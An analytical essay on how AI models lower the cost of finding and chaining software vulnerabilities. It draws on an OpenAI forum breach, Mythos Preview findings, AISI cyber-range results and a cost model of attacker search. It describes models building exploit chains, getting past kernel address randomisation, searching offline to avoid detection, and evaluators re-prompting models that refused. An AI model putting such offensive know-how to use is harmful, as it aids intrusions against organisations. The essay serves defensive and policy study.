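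OpenAI's own behavior supports the same conclusion about identity management. Greg Brockman, its president, reported that the company at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they found and fixed some serious problems. 吕 describes this as part of a wider security review after the breach. Brockman also writes in *The Defender’s Window* that OpenAI now uses its models to search continuously for misconfigurations, accounts with too many permissions and "unintentional trust boundaries". OpenAI would be unlikely to keep searching if it expected to find these problems rarely.

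Trent largely accepts the point about cost, writing in the same post that the cost of turning a known kind of flaw into a working exploit "just collapsed". Trent and someone like Bradbury, who stressed how AI is making sophisticated hacking easier, therefore disagree mostly about which of two necessary causes deserves more emphasis. The researchers needed the login flaw to get past the forum. Without Claude, they might have spent weeks on the exploit or given up and tried another target.

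The day the team spent stuck with Opus 4.8 is the closest thing to evidence of what would have happened without the stronger model. Three skilled people had the target, the flaw and a good AI assistant, and they still couldn't get in. This suggests that building the exploit was a real obstacle and that a better model helped overcome it. But one day is a short time in this kind of work, and the researchers had started on the picture uploads only the day before. Someone might have broken into the forum a month earlier without AI if they had tried hard enough.

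For the argument about complexity, it matters more which parts of the work became easier. The usual reply to Trent is that AI has made it easier both to find ordinary lapses and to combine them. The record supports the first part well. Opus 4.8 found that fixes were missing from a component that Discourse's own dependency lists didn't mention, Opus 5 helped make the flaw usable, and the later campaign did the same with other companies' systems.

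There is much less evidence about joining flaws together. The researchers themselves had the idea of connecting the forum to the rest of OpenAI, before they had any exploit. No account mentions Claude helping to discover the login flaw. The HEIF Heist campaign doesn't supply the missing evidence, because its published results mostly show the team getting in through the same kind of initial flaw at many companies, not finding a second flaw behind it. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI has not publicly described the login flaw, so outsiders can't judge how hard it was to spot or whether a model would have noticed it. Brockman's account suggests that models can find such connections, but OpenAI's defenders can let a model read the company's configuration, while Hacktron had to work from outside.

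## Why complexity slows attackers, and what changes when the search is automated

Complexity can hide routes into a system, but it also creates them, so a complicated system is safer than a simple one only if the hiding matters more. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, has argued since the 1990s that it doesn't. In *A Plea for Simplicity*, Schneier (1999) called complexity the worst enemy of security. Testers can check that a product does what it should, but no amount of testing shows that it does nothing else, so someone must also analyze how it could fail. Every option, interface and interaction makes that analysis harder, as do connections between products. For example, a rogue printer driver could compromise a whole Windows NT machine, although hardly anyone thought of printer drivers as a security matter.

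In an interview for *Words of Warning from a Cyber-Security Guru* (1999), Schneier said that potential flaws multiply "exponentially" as software gets more complex. This is nearly literal for on/off options, since ten of them give 1,024 configurations and twenty give more than a million. According to the same article, attackers were already concentrating on the points where features or programs interact. In *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*, Schneier and Vance (2025) restated the principle that complex systems are easier to attack and harder to secure.

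A complex system can have many flaws and still take a long time to break into, if most of the flaws are useless to an attacker and it takes days to find out which ones are useful. Schneier also wrote in 1999 that almost nobody bothers to do the analysis, because it takes so much time and money. That was presumably true of most attackers as well as most defenders, and security through complexity depended on it.

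### The older debate about secrecy and effort

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The famous one is that the cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its code books, tables and devices, though it could depend on the secrecy of the key. He required this because many officers had to carry the material, and the army could lose some of it in any engagement.

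Kerckhoffs also answered an early argument for relying on effort, which held that a cipher only had to resist for three or four hours because battlefield orders soon go out of date. He replied to the authorities who made it that some messages matter for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has solved one message can also instantly read every other message in the same key. The enemy does the search once and uses the result many times, as an attacker does with an exploit for a widely used program.

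Kerckhoffs had reason to distrust estimates of how long a cipher would hold. During the Russo-Turkish War, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the official who handled coded messages was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer solved it in a few hours. Kerckhoffs also wrote that further complicating one family of ciphers made them impractical without making them much harder to break. He still accepted effort as a form of protection, since his first requirement was that a cipher be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.

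In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT applied similar thinking to computers. They argued that designers should keep protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible, a principle they called "economy of mechanism." Ordinary use doesn't reveal mistakes that let the wrong person in, because ordinary users don't try to get in where they shouldn't. Someone has to look for these mistakes by inspecting the design line by line, which is feasible only if the design is small.

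They also discussed the "work factor", the effort needed to get around a defense compared with the attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. If each guess takes five seconds at a keyboard, trying them all takes about 26 days without a break. A computer that makes a million guesses a second can try them all in less than half a second, even though the password is just as complex.

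Saltzer and Schroeder thought this kind of calculation rarely works for computer systems. An attacker usually gets in by finding an error in how somebody built the defense, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take. A company that relied on complexity was therefore relying on a work factor nobody had measured, so it has no simple way of knowing how much protection it has lost.

The best theoretical case for hiding how a system works is Pavlovic's *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011). Since the 1970s, cryptographers have assumed that attackers have limited computing power, and modern encryption depends on this. But they still assume that attackers will find any method of attack that exists. Pavlovic called this treating the attacker as an omnipotent programmer and saw no good reason for it. Real attackers have limited ingenuity, so a defender could in principle gain from programs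 that are easy to build and hard to figure out. Pavlovic offered this as a research direction, not a finished technique. AI tools weaken the case for it because it depends on programming ability being scarce, and they add to that ability.

### A simple cost model

An attack pays when the chance of success times the value of the prize is greater than the cost of the search:

*p × V > C*

Here *p* is the chance that the search finds a working route, *V* is what the route is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of the search.

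A hypothetical company has 40 minor flaws, none dangerous alone. An attacker wants to know whether any flaw gives the access needed to use another. Order matters, because flaw A may give access to flaw B but not the reverse, so there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 pairs to test. If an expert needs two hours for each pair and costs $150 an hour, testing them all costs $468,000 and takes 3,120 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. By then the company will have changed much of its software. If an AI system can test a pair for $2 of computing, the same search costs $3,120, and many copies can work at once.

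If the attacker thinks there is a one in ten chance that at least one of the pairs works, the prize has to be worth more than $4.68 million to justify the search at the experts' price, but only more than $31,200 at the computing price. Few companies hold something that a thief could sell for $4.68 million, but many hold something worth $31,200. On this model, the biggest change is for small and medium-sized organizations that were never worth an expert's time.

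The $2 is a guess and may be too low. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some real costs for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000, or up to $20 a run, and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the relevant cost is that of the whole search. Looking for a flaw is a different job from testing a pair, but at $20 a pair the invented search would cost $31,200, a fifteenth of the experts' price.

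In the same model, the two effects of complexity work against each other. If exactly one of the 1,560 pairs works, an attacker who tests them in random order needs about 780 tests on average. Doubling the number of flaws to 80 gives 6,320 pairs. If there is still only one working pair, the average rises to about 3,160 tests, and the added complexity has helped the company. But if the number of working pairs has also quadrupled, to four, the attacker needs only about 1,260 tests on average, roughly 60 percent more than before, while a defender who wants to close every route has four times as many pairs to check. Complexity helps a lot only when it adds dead ends much faster than working routes, and nobody designs a company's network to do that.

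Longer chains are another matter. The table keeps the same prices and assumes that a longer chain takes no more time to test.

| Flaws in the chain | Possible chains | Cost with experts | Cost with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,560 | $468,000 | $3,120 |
| 3 | 59,280 | $17.8 million | $118,560 |
| 4 | 2,193,360 | $658 million | $4.4 million |

Each extra flaw multiplies the search by nearly 40, so even a 150-fold fall in price lets an attacker search chains only a little more than one link longer. The budget that once covered testing every pair of flaws now covers every chain of three, but nowhere near every chain of four. By this arithmetic, a route as long as the one from OpenAI's forum to its code would be far too expensive to find.

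Attackers choose where to look rather than testing every alternative. Hacktron's researchers, for example, guessed that the forum's login would lead somewhere. Mythos Preview also seems to reason about what it needs next. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it chained two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that this ability to build complete chains was part of what concerned them most.

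Good judgment makes the human search cheaper too. If an expert can dismiss nine out of ten pairs at a glance, the search costs $46,800 instead of $468,000, and the AI system's cost advantage falls from 150-fold to 15-fold. How much AI lowers the cost therefore depends on whether it can choose which pairs to test as well as test them.

### Who gives up first when a search is expensive

The same inequality applies to researchers who look for flaws to report. Suppose a criminal could sell a route into the invented company for $1 million, while a bounty program would pay $6,500, the amount OpenAI paid Hacktron. If the search costs $468,000, the criminal profits on average when the chance of success is above 47 percent. The bounty hunter loses money even if success is certain, so an expensive search deters honest researchers before it deters criminals. If the search costs $3,120, the criminal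 needs only a 0.3 percent chance of success to break even, and the bounty hunter needs 48 percent.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, prove a version of this result with game theory. In their simplest model, two hackers each choose between two systems that are identical except that one is harder to examine. A well-meaning hacker reports any flaw, while a malicious one exploits it for a larger gain. If both choose rationally, the malicious hacker is more likely to examine the harder system, and so more likely to find a flaw there first. Park and Park extend this to many hackers and systems.

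The proof models deliberate secrecy, but its result depends on the cost of examining a system, which complexity also raises. This is a reason to doubt that complexity was ever as protective as it looked, since it also kept away people who would have helped. It also suggests that cheaper searches could bring those people back, a benefit that Sasidharan and Nair's argument leaves out. The proof doesn't establish this benefit, because it compares systems with different costs at one moment and assumes that at least some honest hackers can examine the open system for free.

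### Friction and hard barriers

Most attacks have to get past several defenses in a row. If the chances of getting past each one are independent, the chance of getting past all of them is their product.

| Four defenses, and the attacker's chance at each | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|
| 50% at each | 6.25% |
| 90% at each | 65.6% |
| 90% at three, 10% at one | 7.3% |
| 90% at three, 0% at one | 0% |

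From the first row to the second, the attacker's chance of getting past each defense nearly doubles, but the chance of getting through all four rises more than tenfold. Adding more defenses of the same kind is a poor response. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of getting past each one, a company would need 27 of them to bring the chance of getting through them all back below 6.25 percent. Strengthening just one of the four until it stops nine attempts out of ten would reduce the chance almost as much.

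Friction is a defense that makes an attack slower or more expensive but not impossible, such as the difficulty of writing the forum exploit. In the model, friction raises *C* or lowers the attacker's chance of success at a step, but not to zero. A hard barrier sets the chance at one step to zero, so the product of the chances stays at zero however good the attacker becomes at the other steps. A correctly enforced token scope would have been a hard barrier against using the forum's tokens in ChatGPT.

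Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds, except against a hard barrier, which no number of attempts will get through. An attacker with a 6.25 percent chance per attempt has about a 51 percent chance of at least one success in 11 independent attempts, and about 92 percent in 40. People get tired or run out of money long before then, but software can keep trying.

Carlini and colleagues draw the same distinction in their April post. They write that some defenses make exploitation tedious instead of impossible, and that models working at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. Defenses that rely on "friction rather than hard barriers" may therefore become considerably weaker against attackers who use models. This directly supports Sasidharan and Nair's argument, though the claim is tentative and the post comes from the company that makes the model.

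Their examples of hard barriers are less convincing. One is KASLR, the version of address randomization that protects the kernel, the core of an operating system. The same post explains how Mythos Preview got around it by first using a different flaw to read where things were in memory. KASLR can stop an attacker who has only one flaw, but it only delays one who can find a second and combine the two. Many defenses are likewise hard barriers only while everything around them holds, and become friction when an attacker can chain flaws together.

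Some defenses also fail to cover the code an attacker exploits. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave complete control of a server to anyone who could reach its file-sharing service. FreeBSD had a standard protection against that type of flaw, but it covered only certain kinds of code, and the faulty code was not among them. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged the flaw harmless from reading the code if the model had not built a working exploit.

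Hardware barriers also deserve some caution. A passage posted on Schneier on Security (2026) in May describes a small team using Mythos Preview to attack the macOS kernel on Apple's M5 chip. The team had a working exploit in under a week, although Apple had spent five years building layers of protection against such attacks.

Defensive layers that are each imperfect could still stop a very capable model in April 2026. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to turn any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's layered defenses. Better models have come out since then, so that result may not last.

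### What the model leaves out

The multiplication assumes the steps are independent, and often they aren't. If four defenses run on the same operating system and one flaw in it disables them all, an attacker with a 50 percent chance of finding that flaw has a 50 percent chance overall, rather than 6 percent. Attempts can depend on each other too. A model that misses a flaw once may miss it every time for the same reason, so 40 attempts may be little better than one.

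Probably the most important search cost left out so far is checking false leads, where an AI system reports that a pair of flaws works when it doesn't. Suppose this happens with one pair in twenty in the invented company, and each check takes an expert two hours. Checking the 78 false leads would cost $23,400, over seven times as much as the computing. Even if computing were free, an attacker who needs an expert to check one result in twenty would still spend at least a twentieth of what it costs to do everything by hand.

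It is unclear how often models raise false alarms. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and David Lie complain that Anthropic didn't publish the false-alarm rate for Mythos Preview's unfiltered output. They add that researchers tested similar models and found that those that catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent flaws in correct code.

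How easily an automated search can check its results depends on the type of flaw. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) describes finding exploits as a clearly defined search with verifiable results. That is true of memory errors like the one in libheif, because a standard tool can confirm them automatically by detecting the illegal memory access. Carlini and colleagues say they lose this near-perfect check with logic flaws, where a program runs smoothly but permits something it shouldn't. OpenAI's login mistake was a logic flaw. An outsider could easily confirm it by trying a token on another service, but only on OpenAI's live systems, where somebody might notice.

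The model also treats every target alike. Schneier and Lie expect language models to do best on widely used software, which resembles their training data, and worst on things like industrial controllers and regional banking systems. Unusual systems may therefore keep more of their protection for now, except against attackers who already know the field and use a language model to work faster. One reader of the blog replied that such software is usually so insecure that nobody needs Mythos to break it, which would mean its owners are relying on attackers' lack of interest.

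### Whether defenders can use the same search

A company can run the same tools on its own systems, and unlike an outsider, it has the source code and configuration files and doesn't have to hide. Carlini and colleagues show that having the source code is becoming less of an advantage for software that customers install, because Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from the compiled program. An attacker can't do that with a program that runs only on the company's own servers, such as a login service.

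Fixing flaws also helps the defender because the number of pairs falls faster than the number of flaws. If the invented company fixes 20 of its 40 flaws, the number of possible two-step routes falls by about three-quarters, from 1,560 to 380. The company doesn't need to know which routes worked.

People disagree about how much searching is enough. Willison (2026) quotes Breunig's rule that defenders must spend more on discovering exploits than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Breunig compares this to proof of work, which Bitcoin uses to make cheating require a lot of computing power. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, thinks the comparison is wrong because enough computing always finds an answer in proof of work. He argues that repeated searches of the same code with the same model eventually repeat earlier ones, and after that the model's intelligence limits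 what they can find.

If Sanfilippo is right, a defender can reach a point where further searching finds little, and an attacker with the same model and ten times the budget gains hardly anything. The danger then comes from attackers with a better model than the defender's. Sanfilippo's account seems closer to how software works, since a program contains a finite number of flaws. But large companies change their code every day, so the search is never finished.

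Defenders have a harder time fixing flaws than finding them. When Carlini and colleagues published their post, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Part of the delay comes from Anthropic checking reports before sending them. An attacker can use a flaw the day it is found, while a defender has to write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. When Hacktron used the libheif flaw, a fix had existed for about a year. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that defenders may not keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer obstacles to automation.

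Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed random input to other software and detect crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers at first, and people worried that attackers would benefit most, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. That precedent is encouraging for companies that write their own software and can ship fixes quickly, but less so for a company that runs hundreds of products from other suppliers and has to wait for each one to release a fix.

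### Whether a noisy search gives the attacker away

An automated search makes many failed attempts, which leave traces. Suppose each test in the invented example has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm that somebody reads. An attacker who tests all 1,560 pairs on the live system then has about a 21 percent chance of going unnoticed. If the chance of an alarm is one in 200 per test, the chance of going unnoticed falls to about 0.04 percent. An attacker who is caught can lose the whole investment, so detection can make a cheap search unprofitable without blocking any step.

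Pavlovic gives a more general reason for optimism. To keep an attacker out, defenders have to guard every way in, while the attacker needs only one. Once the attacker is inside, the advantage shifts to the defenders, who need to find only one of the attacker's traces.

But attackers can do much of their searching away from the live system. Hacktron worked out its exploit on a copy of the forum software, where OpenAI couldn't see the attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 sets off an alarm, an attacker who makes only ten attempts on the live system has a 99 percent chance of escaping notice. Detection is therefore most useful for the parts of a route that an attacker can't copy, such as a company's login service or its internal network. Somebody also has to look at the alarms, and hardly any of the targets in Hacktron's wider campaign seem to have done so.

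### Whether complexity can still work when it is deliberate

Randomized memory layouts make a system harder to predict, and Anthropic's researchers still recommend them. This complexity differs from that of old, tangled servers because the operating system draws a new layout at random, and the defender doesn't have to understand or maintain it. The method is public and only the current layout is secret, so the layout works much like a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. An attacker who learns one machine's layout learns nothing about the next machine's. The protection fails if something reveals the layout, and Carlini and colleagues mention a case where the Linux kernel exposed one of its memory addresses by design.

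Decoys are equally old. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a 1970s proposal to secretly build apparent flaws into a system and watch for anyone who tried to use them. Such decoys are now less useful for wasting an attacker's time. If the invented company adds 40 fake flaws to its 40 real ones, testing every pair by computer costs $12,640 instead of $3,120, which would deter almost no one. But about three-quarters of the pairs now include at least one decoy, so an attacker who tests five random pairs on the live system has less than a one in 1,000 chance of avoiding every decoy.

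Decoys work only while the attacker can't tell them from real flaws, and a model that is good at spotting flaws may also become good at spotting fakes. Decoys are also extra software that somebody has to maintain, and they can contain real flaws of their own. They are most likely to be worth the effort when they are very simple, such as a password that opens nothing and triggers an alert when somebody tries it.

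## How well AI systems chain vulnerabilities in tests and in real attacks

The cost model uses guessed prices. In the OpenAI breach, people thought of combining the two flaws. Researchers have mostly used cyber ranges to study whether AI systems can find such connections themselves. These are simulated computer networks that a model attacks from start to finish without help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published several sets of range results in 2026.

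### Attacks on simulated company networks

The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as a sequence of 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. Some steps, such as exploring the network, don't use a new vulnerability. AISI planted the weaknesses and arranged them in order, so there is always a route to find.

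According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview, which AISI also tested, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

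On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Its protections include single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators and automated security software on the machines. Nobody deliberately built in a route for attackers, which is the most important detail for the argument about complexity. Each model started on one machine with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

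| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
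| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The later Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack more often than the seven-step one, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. The cost model was too simple because it was based only on attack length.

Longer attacks require a model to be more reliable at each step. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished three runs in ten would get past each step about 96.3 percent of the time, and one that finished six in ten would do so about 98.4 percent of the time. A gain of about two percentage points at each step would therefore double the number of complete attacks. With only ten runs, though, luck alone could explain the difference between three successes and six. Luck can't easily explain the 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy, which would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening if GPT-6.2 Astra's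 true success rate were below about 78 percent.

Models also get further with more computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step and a seven-step range. Each doubling of computing added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. This is some evidence against Sanfilippo's view that repeated searching soon stops being useful. However, he was writing about searches of the same code, whereas a model on a range reaches new machines to search as it advances.

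### What an attack costs

In April, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) used AISI's data to calculate that a human expert could do the same job as Mythos Preview more cheaply, quickly and reliably. That was a reasonable objection to a model that failed seven times in ten, because an attacker also pays for failed attempts.

It no longer holds for the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, with no failed runs to add to the cost. At $150 an hour, an expert who needed 20 hours for The Last Ones would cost $3,000, and AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours on Zero Energy and cost $429, more than twice as much as GPT-6.2 Astra.

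News reports have focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some contrast it with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9 points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it. A skilled human attacker would also have needed less than five months to get through the range.

### No defenders, and a head start

Like many ranges, these networks had no security team watching for intruders and removing them. The Last Ones also had little defensive software. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no staff or AI system responded to its alarms. A model could therefore attack without trying to avoid detection. AISI's results don't show how often Astra would have succeeded if one suspicious action had been enough to get it disconnected.

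That omission is fairly realistic for some important networks, which are evidently not much better watched than a range. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes an exercise in which teams from the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two critical infrastructure organizations and took control of the whole network domain in both. Only one organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organizations are too few to estimate how common such failures are.

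Other features of Zero Energy helped the models. A mistake in its router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside, so AISI treats the test as one in which the attacker already has a foothold. AISI also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off too, so the results don't reflect what a member of the public could do with Astra.

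The router mistake makes the test a weaker measure of the ability to break in from outside, but real networks contain mistakes of this kind too. Specialists designed Zero Energy carefully and had its security architecture reviewed, yet they still left an unintended path open. OpenAI's overly permissive login tokens were a similar oversight.

In other respects Zero Energy was harder than a real target. Internet access was off, and the network was small and tidy, without the old servers and forgotten accounts that most companies accumulate. Thesis9 notes that the small size left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI compared several models on one network, whereas a direct test of Sasidharan and Nair's argument would run one model on several networks of increasing complexity and measure how quickly its success rate fell. The Zero Energy result shows that strong models can find unplanned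 routes through a well-defended network, but not how much clutter would slow them down.

*AgentCyberRange*, an academic project from June 2026, offers some evidence that models still had trouble with hidden parts of a network. It tested AI agents on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The agents completed a meaningful share of the tasks, including some that required moving from a first foothold to other machines. But they often missed less visible ways in, gave different results from one run to the next, and failed to complete longer chains. When defenses were active, they also set off decoys and left warning signs, which supports using simple decoys to catch an automated search. The agents ran on models from before GPT-6, so these failures may be less common now.

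### Five steps through a real system

AISI has also tested models on a system that wasn't built as a test. Its paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of AISI's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. An AI agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.

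One model found a way to access other users' work and data by chaining five independent steps, using less than £150 in tokens. The route didn't require those users to click on anything. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the underlying mistake.

This exercise is the best evidence from the tests for the part of the argument that the OpenAI breach left open, because the weaknesses were real, the owners didn't know about the route, and the model worked out how the steps fitted together. It also shows that a model can find a route without trying every combination. The invented company with 40 flaws has almost 79 million possible chains of five, and testing them all at $2 each would cost about $158 million. A model that finds a five-step route for under £150 must be very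 selective about where it looks.

The agent did start inside, with access that an outsider would first have had to steal. AISI's staff also put in a lot of work building the test and checking the agent's reports. Of the three methods AISI tried, reading the source code with an AI tool was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But an experienced engineer found that many of these flaws were impossible to exploit or less serious than the AI tool had rated them. Checking them took so long that this method needed the most human time of the three. The simple model ignores the cost of checking false leads, which for AISI was larger than the token bill of under £1,000 for the whole project.

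The exercise also tested detection, since the copy had the same alarms as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's actions. A more advanced one flagged some of the cruder ones, such as repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials. AISI's agent had no reason to be careful, and a careful attacker might have avoided those actions.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

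Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which let selected companies look for flaws in their own software first. Skeptics suspected Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and no disaster had followed its release.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for a model released seven months later. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement over Mythos's capabilities to people comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos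 Preview, which was no better than GPT-5.5.

Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits a flaw that somebody has already pointed out. One of them, CyScenarioBench, is closer to a complete attack and counts a run as a success only if it succeeds from beginning to end. Opus 4.8, which Hacktron used to get partway to its forum exploit, succeeded in 16.6 percent of its runs. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 percent, and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7 percent.

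It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organizations, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May were 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and companies that spend far more on searching will find more flaws with almost any decent tool. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That result doesn't settle the question, because recognizing a flaw in a suitable piece of code is easier than finding it in a million lines.

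Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems. However, the earlier checks may have left little to find.

If complexity protects a company by hiding its flaws, a model that only writes better exploits for known flaws seems to leave that protection intact. On this reading, earlier models had already weakened the protection before April by making flaws easier to find, and Mythos Preview added little to that trend.

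When attackers chain vulnerabilities, exploiting one flaw is part of the search for the next. Hacktron's researchers couldn't collect the forum's login tokens until they controlled its server, so without a working exploit they couldn't have learned what those tokens gave access to. Being able to write exploits also makes it easier to sort real flaws from false ones, because a working exploit proves the flaw is real. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious.

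Two Glasswing participants, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs into serious exploits. They used this ability to decide which minor bugs to fix. Both companies sell security products, but their account matches what AISI saw on its own platform.

### How soon others will have these tools

Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse requests, monitor customers and close accounts. These controls don't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking tasks. When another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, AISI asked again. So the time open models take to catch up with closed ones is roughly how long defenders have before attackers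 can use similar abilities without anyone being able to stop them.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the gap on cybersecurity at six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index. In July, AISI estimated four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests, so the higher figure in October doesn't mean the gap has grown.

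If the gap stays at six to seven months, somebody could release an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, by May or June 2027. It could happen sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy. It could also take longer, because AISI found that open-weight models lagged further on ranges than on short tasks, and GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

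Low prices don't make up for this. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same place for the same reason each time.

Open-weight models are already good enough at exploiting single flaws to be dangerous. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI described how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't received them yet. Hacktron used the same sort of delay with libheif. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, so the attacker hardly has to search. The difficult part is writing the exploit, which is the skill in which models improved most clearly in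 2026.

In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from attackers, and agrees. Restrictions can still delay attackers' access, though, and six months is long enough to fix many flaws.

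### Attacks by states and criminals

Evidence from real attacks is much less detailed than evidence from tests. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from a consultancy that works for the US government, lists several cases. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic reported what the consultancy calls the first large-scale espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI tools against several government organizations in an Asian country.

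These cases suggest that AI can carry out most of an intrusion. They are weaker evidence that it chained flaws in ways people wouldn't have, because an automated campaign can succeed with stolen passwords and a single well-known flaw at each target. Investigators can often tell which commands ran and in what order, but rarely whether a person or a model thought of the route. Attackers have no reason to explain, so public reporting probably understates how much they use AI. In the same report, Booz Allen argues for faster investment in AI for both attack and defense, which would benefit companies like it.

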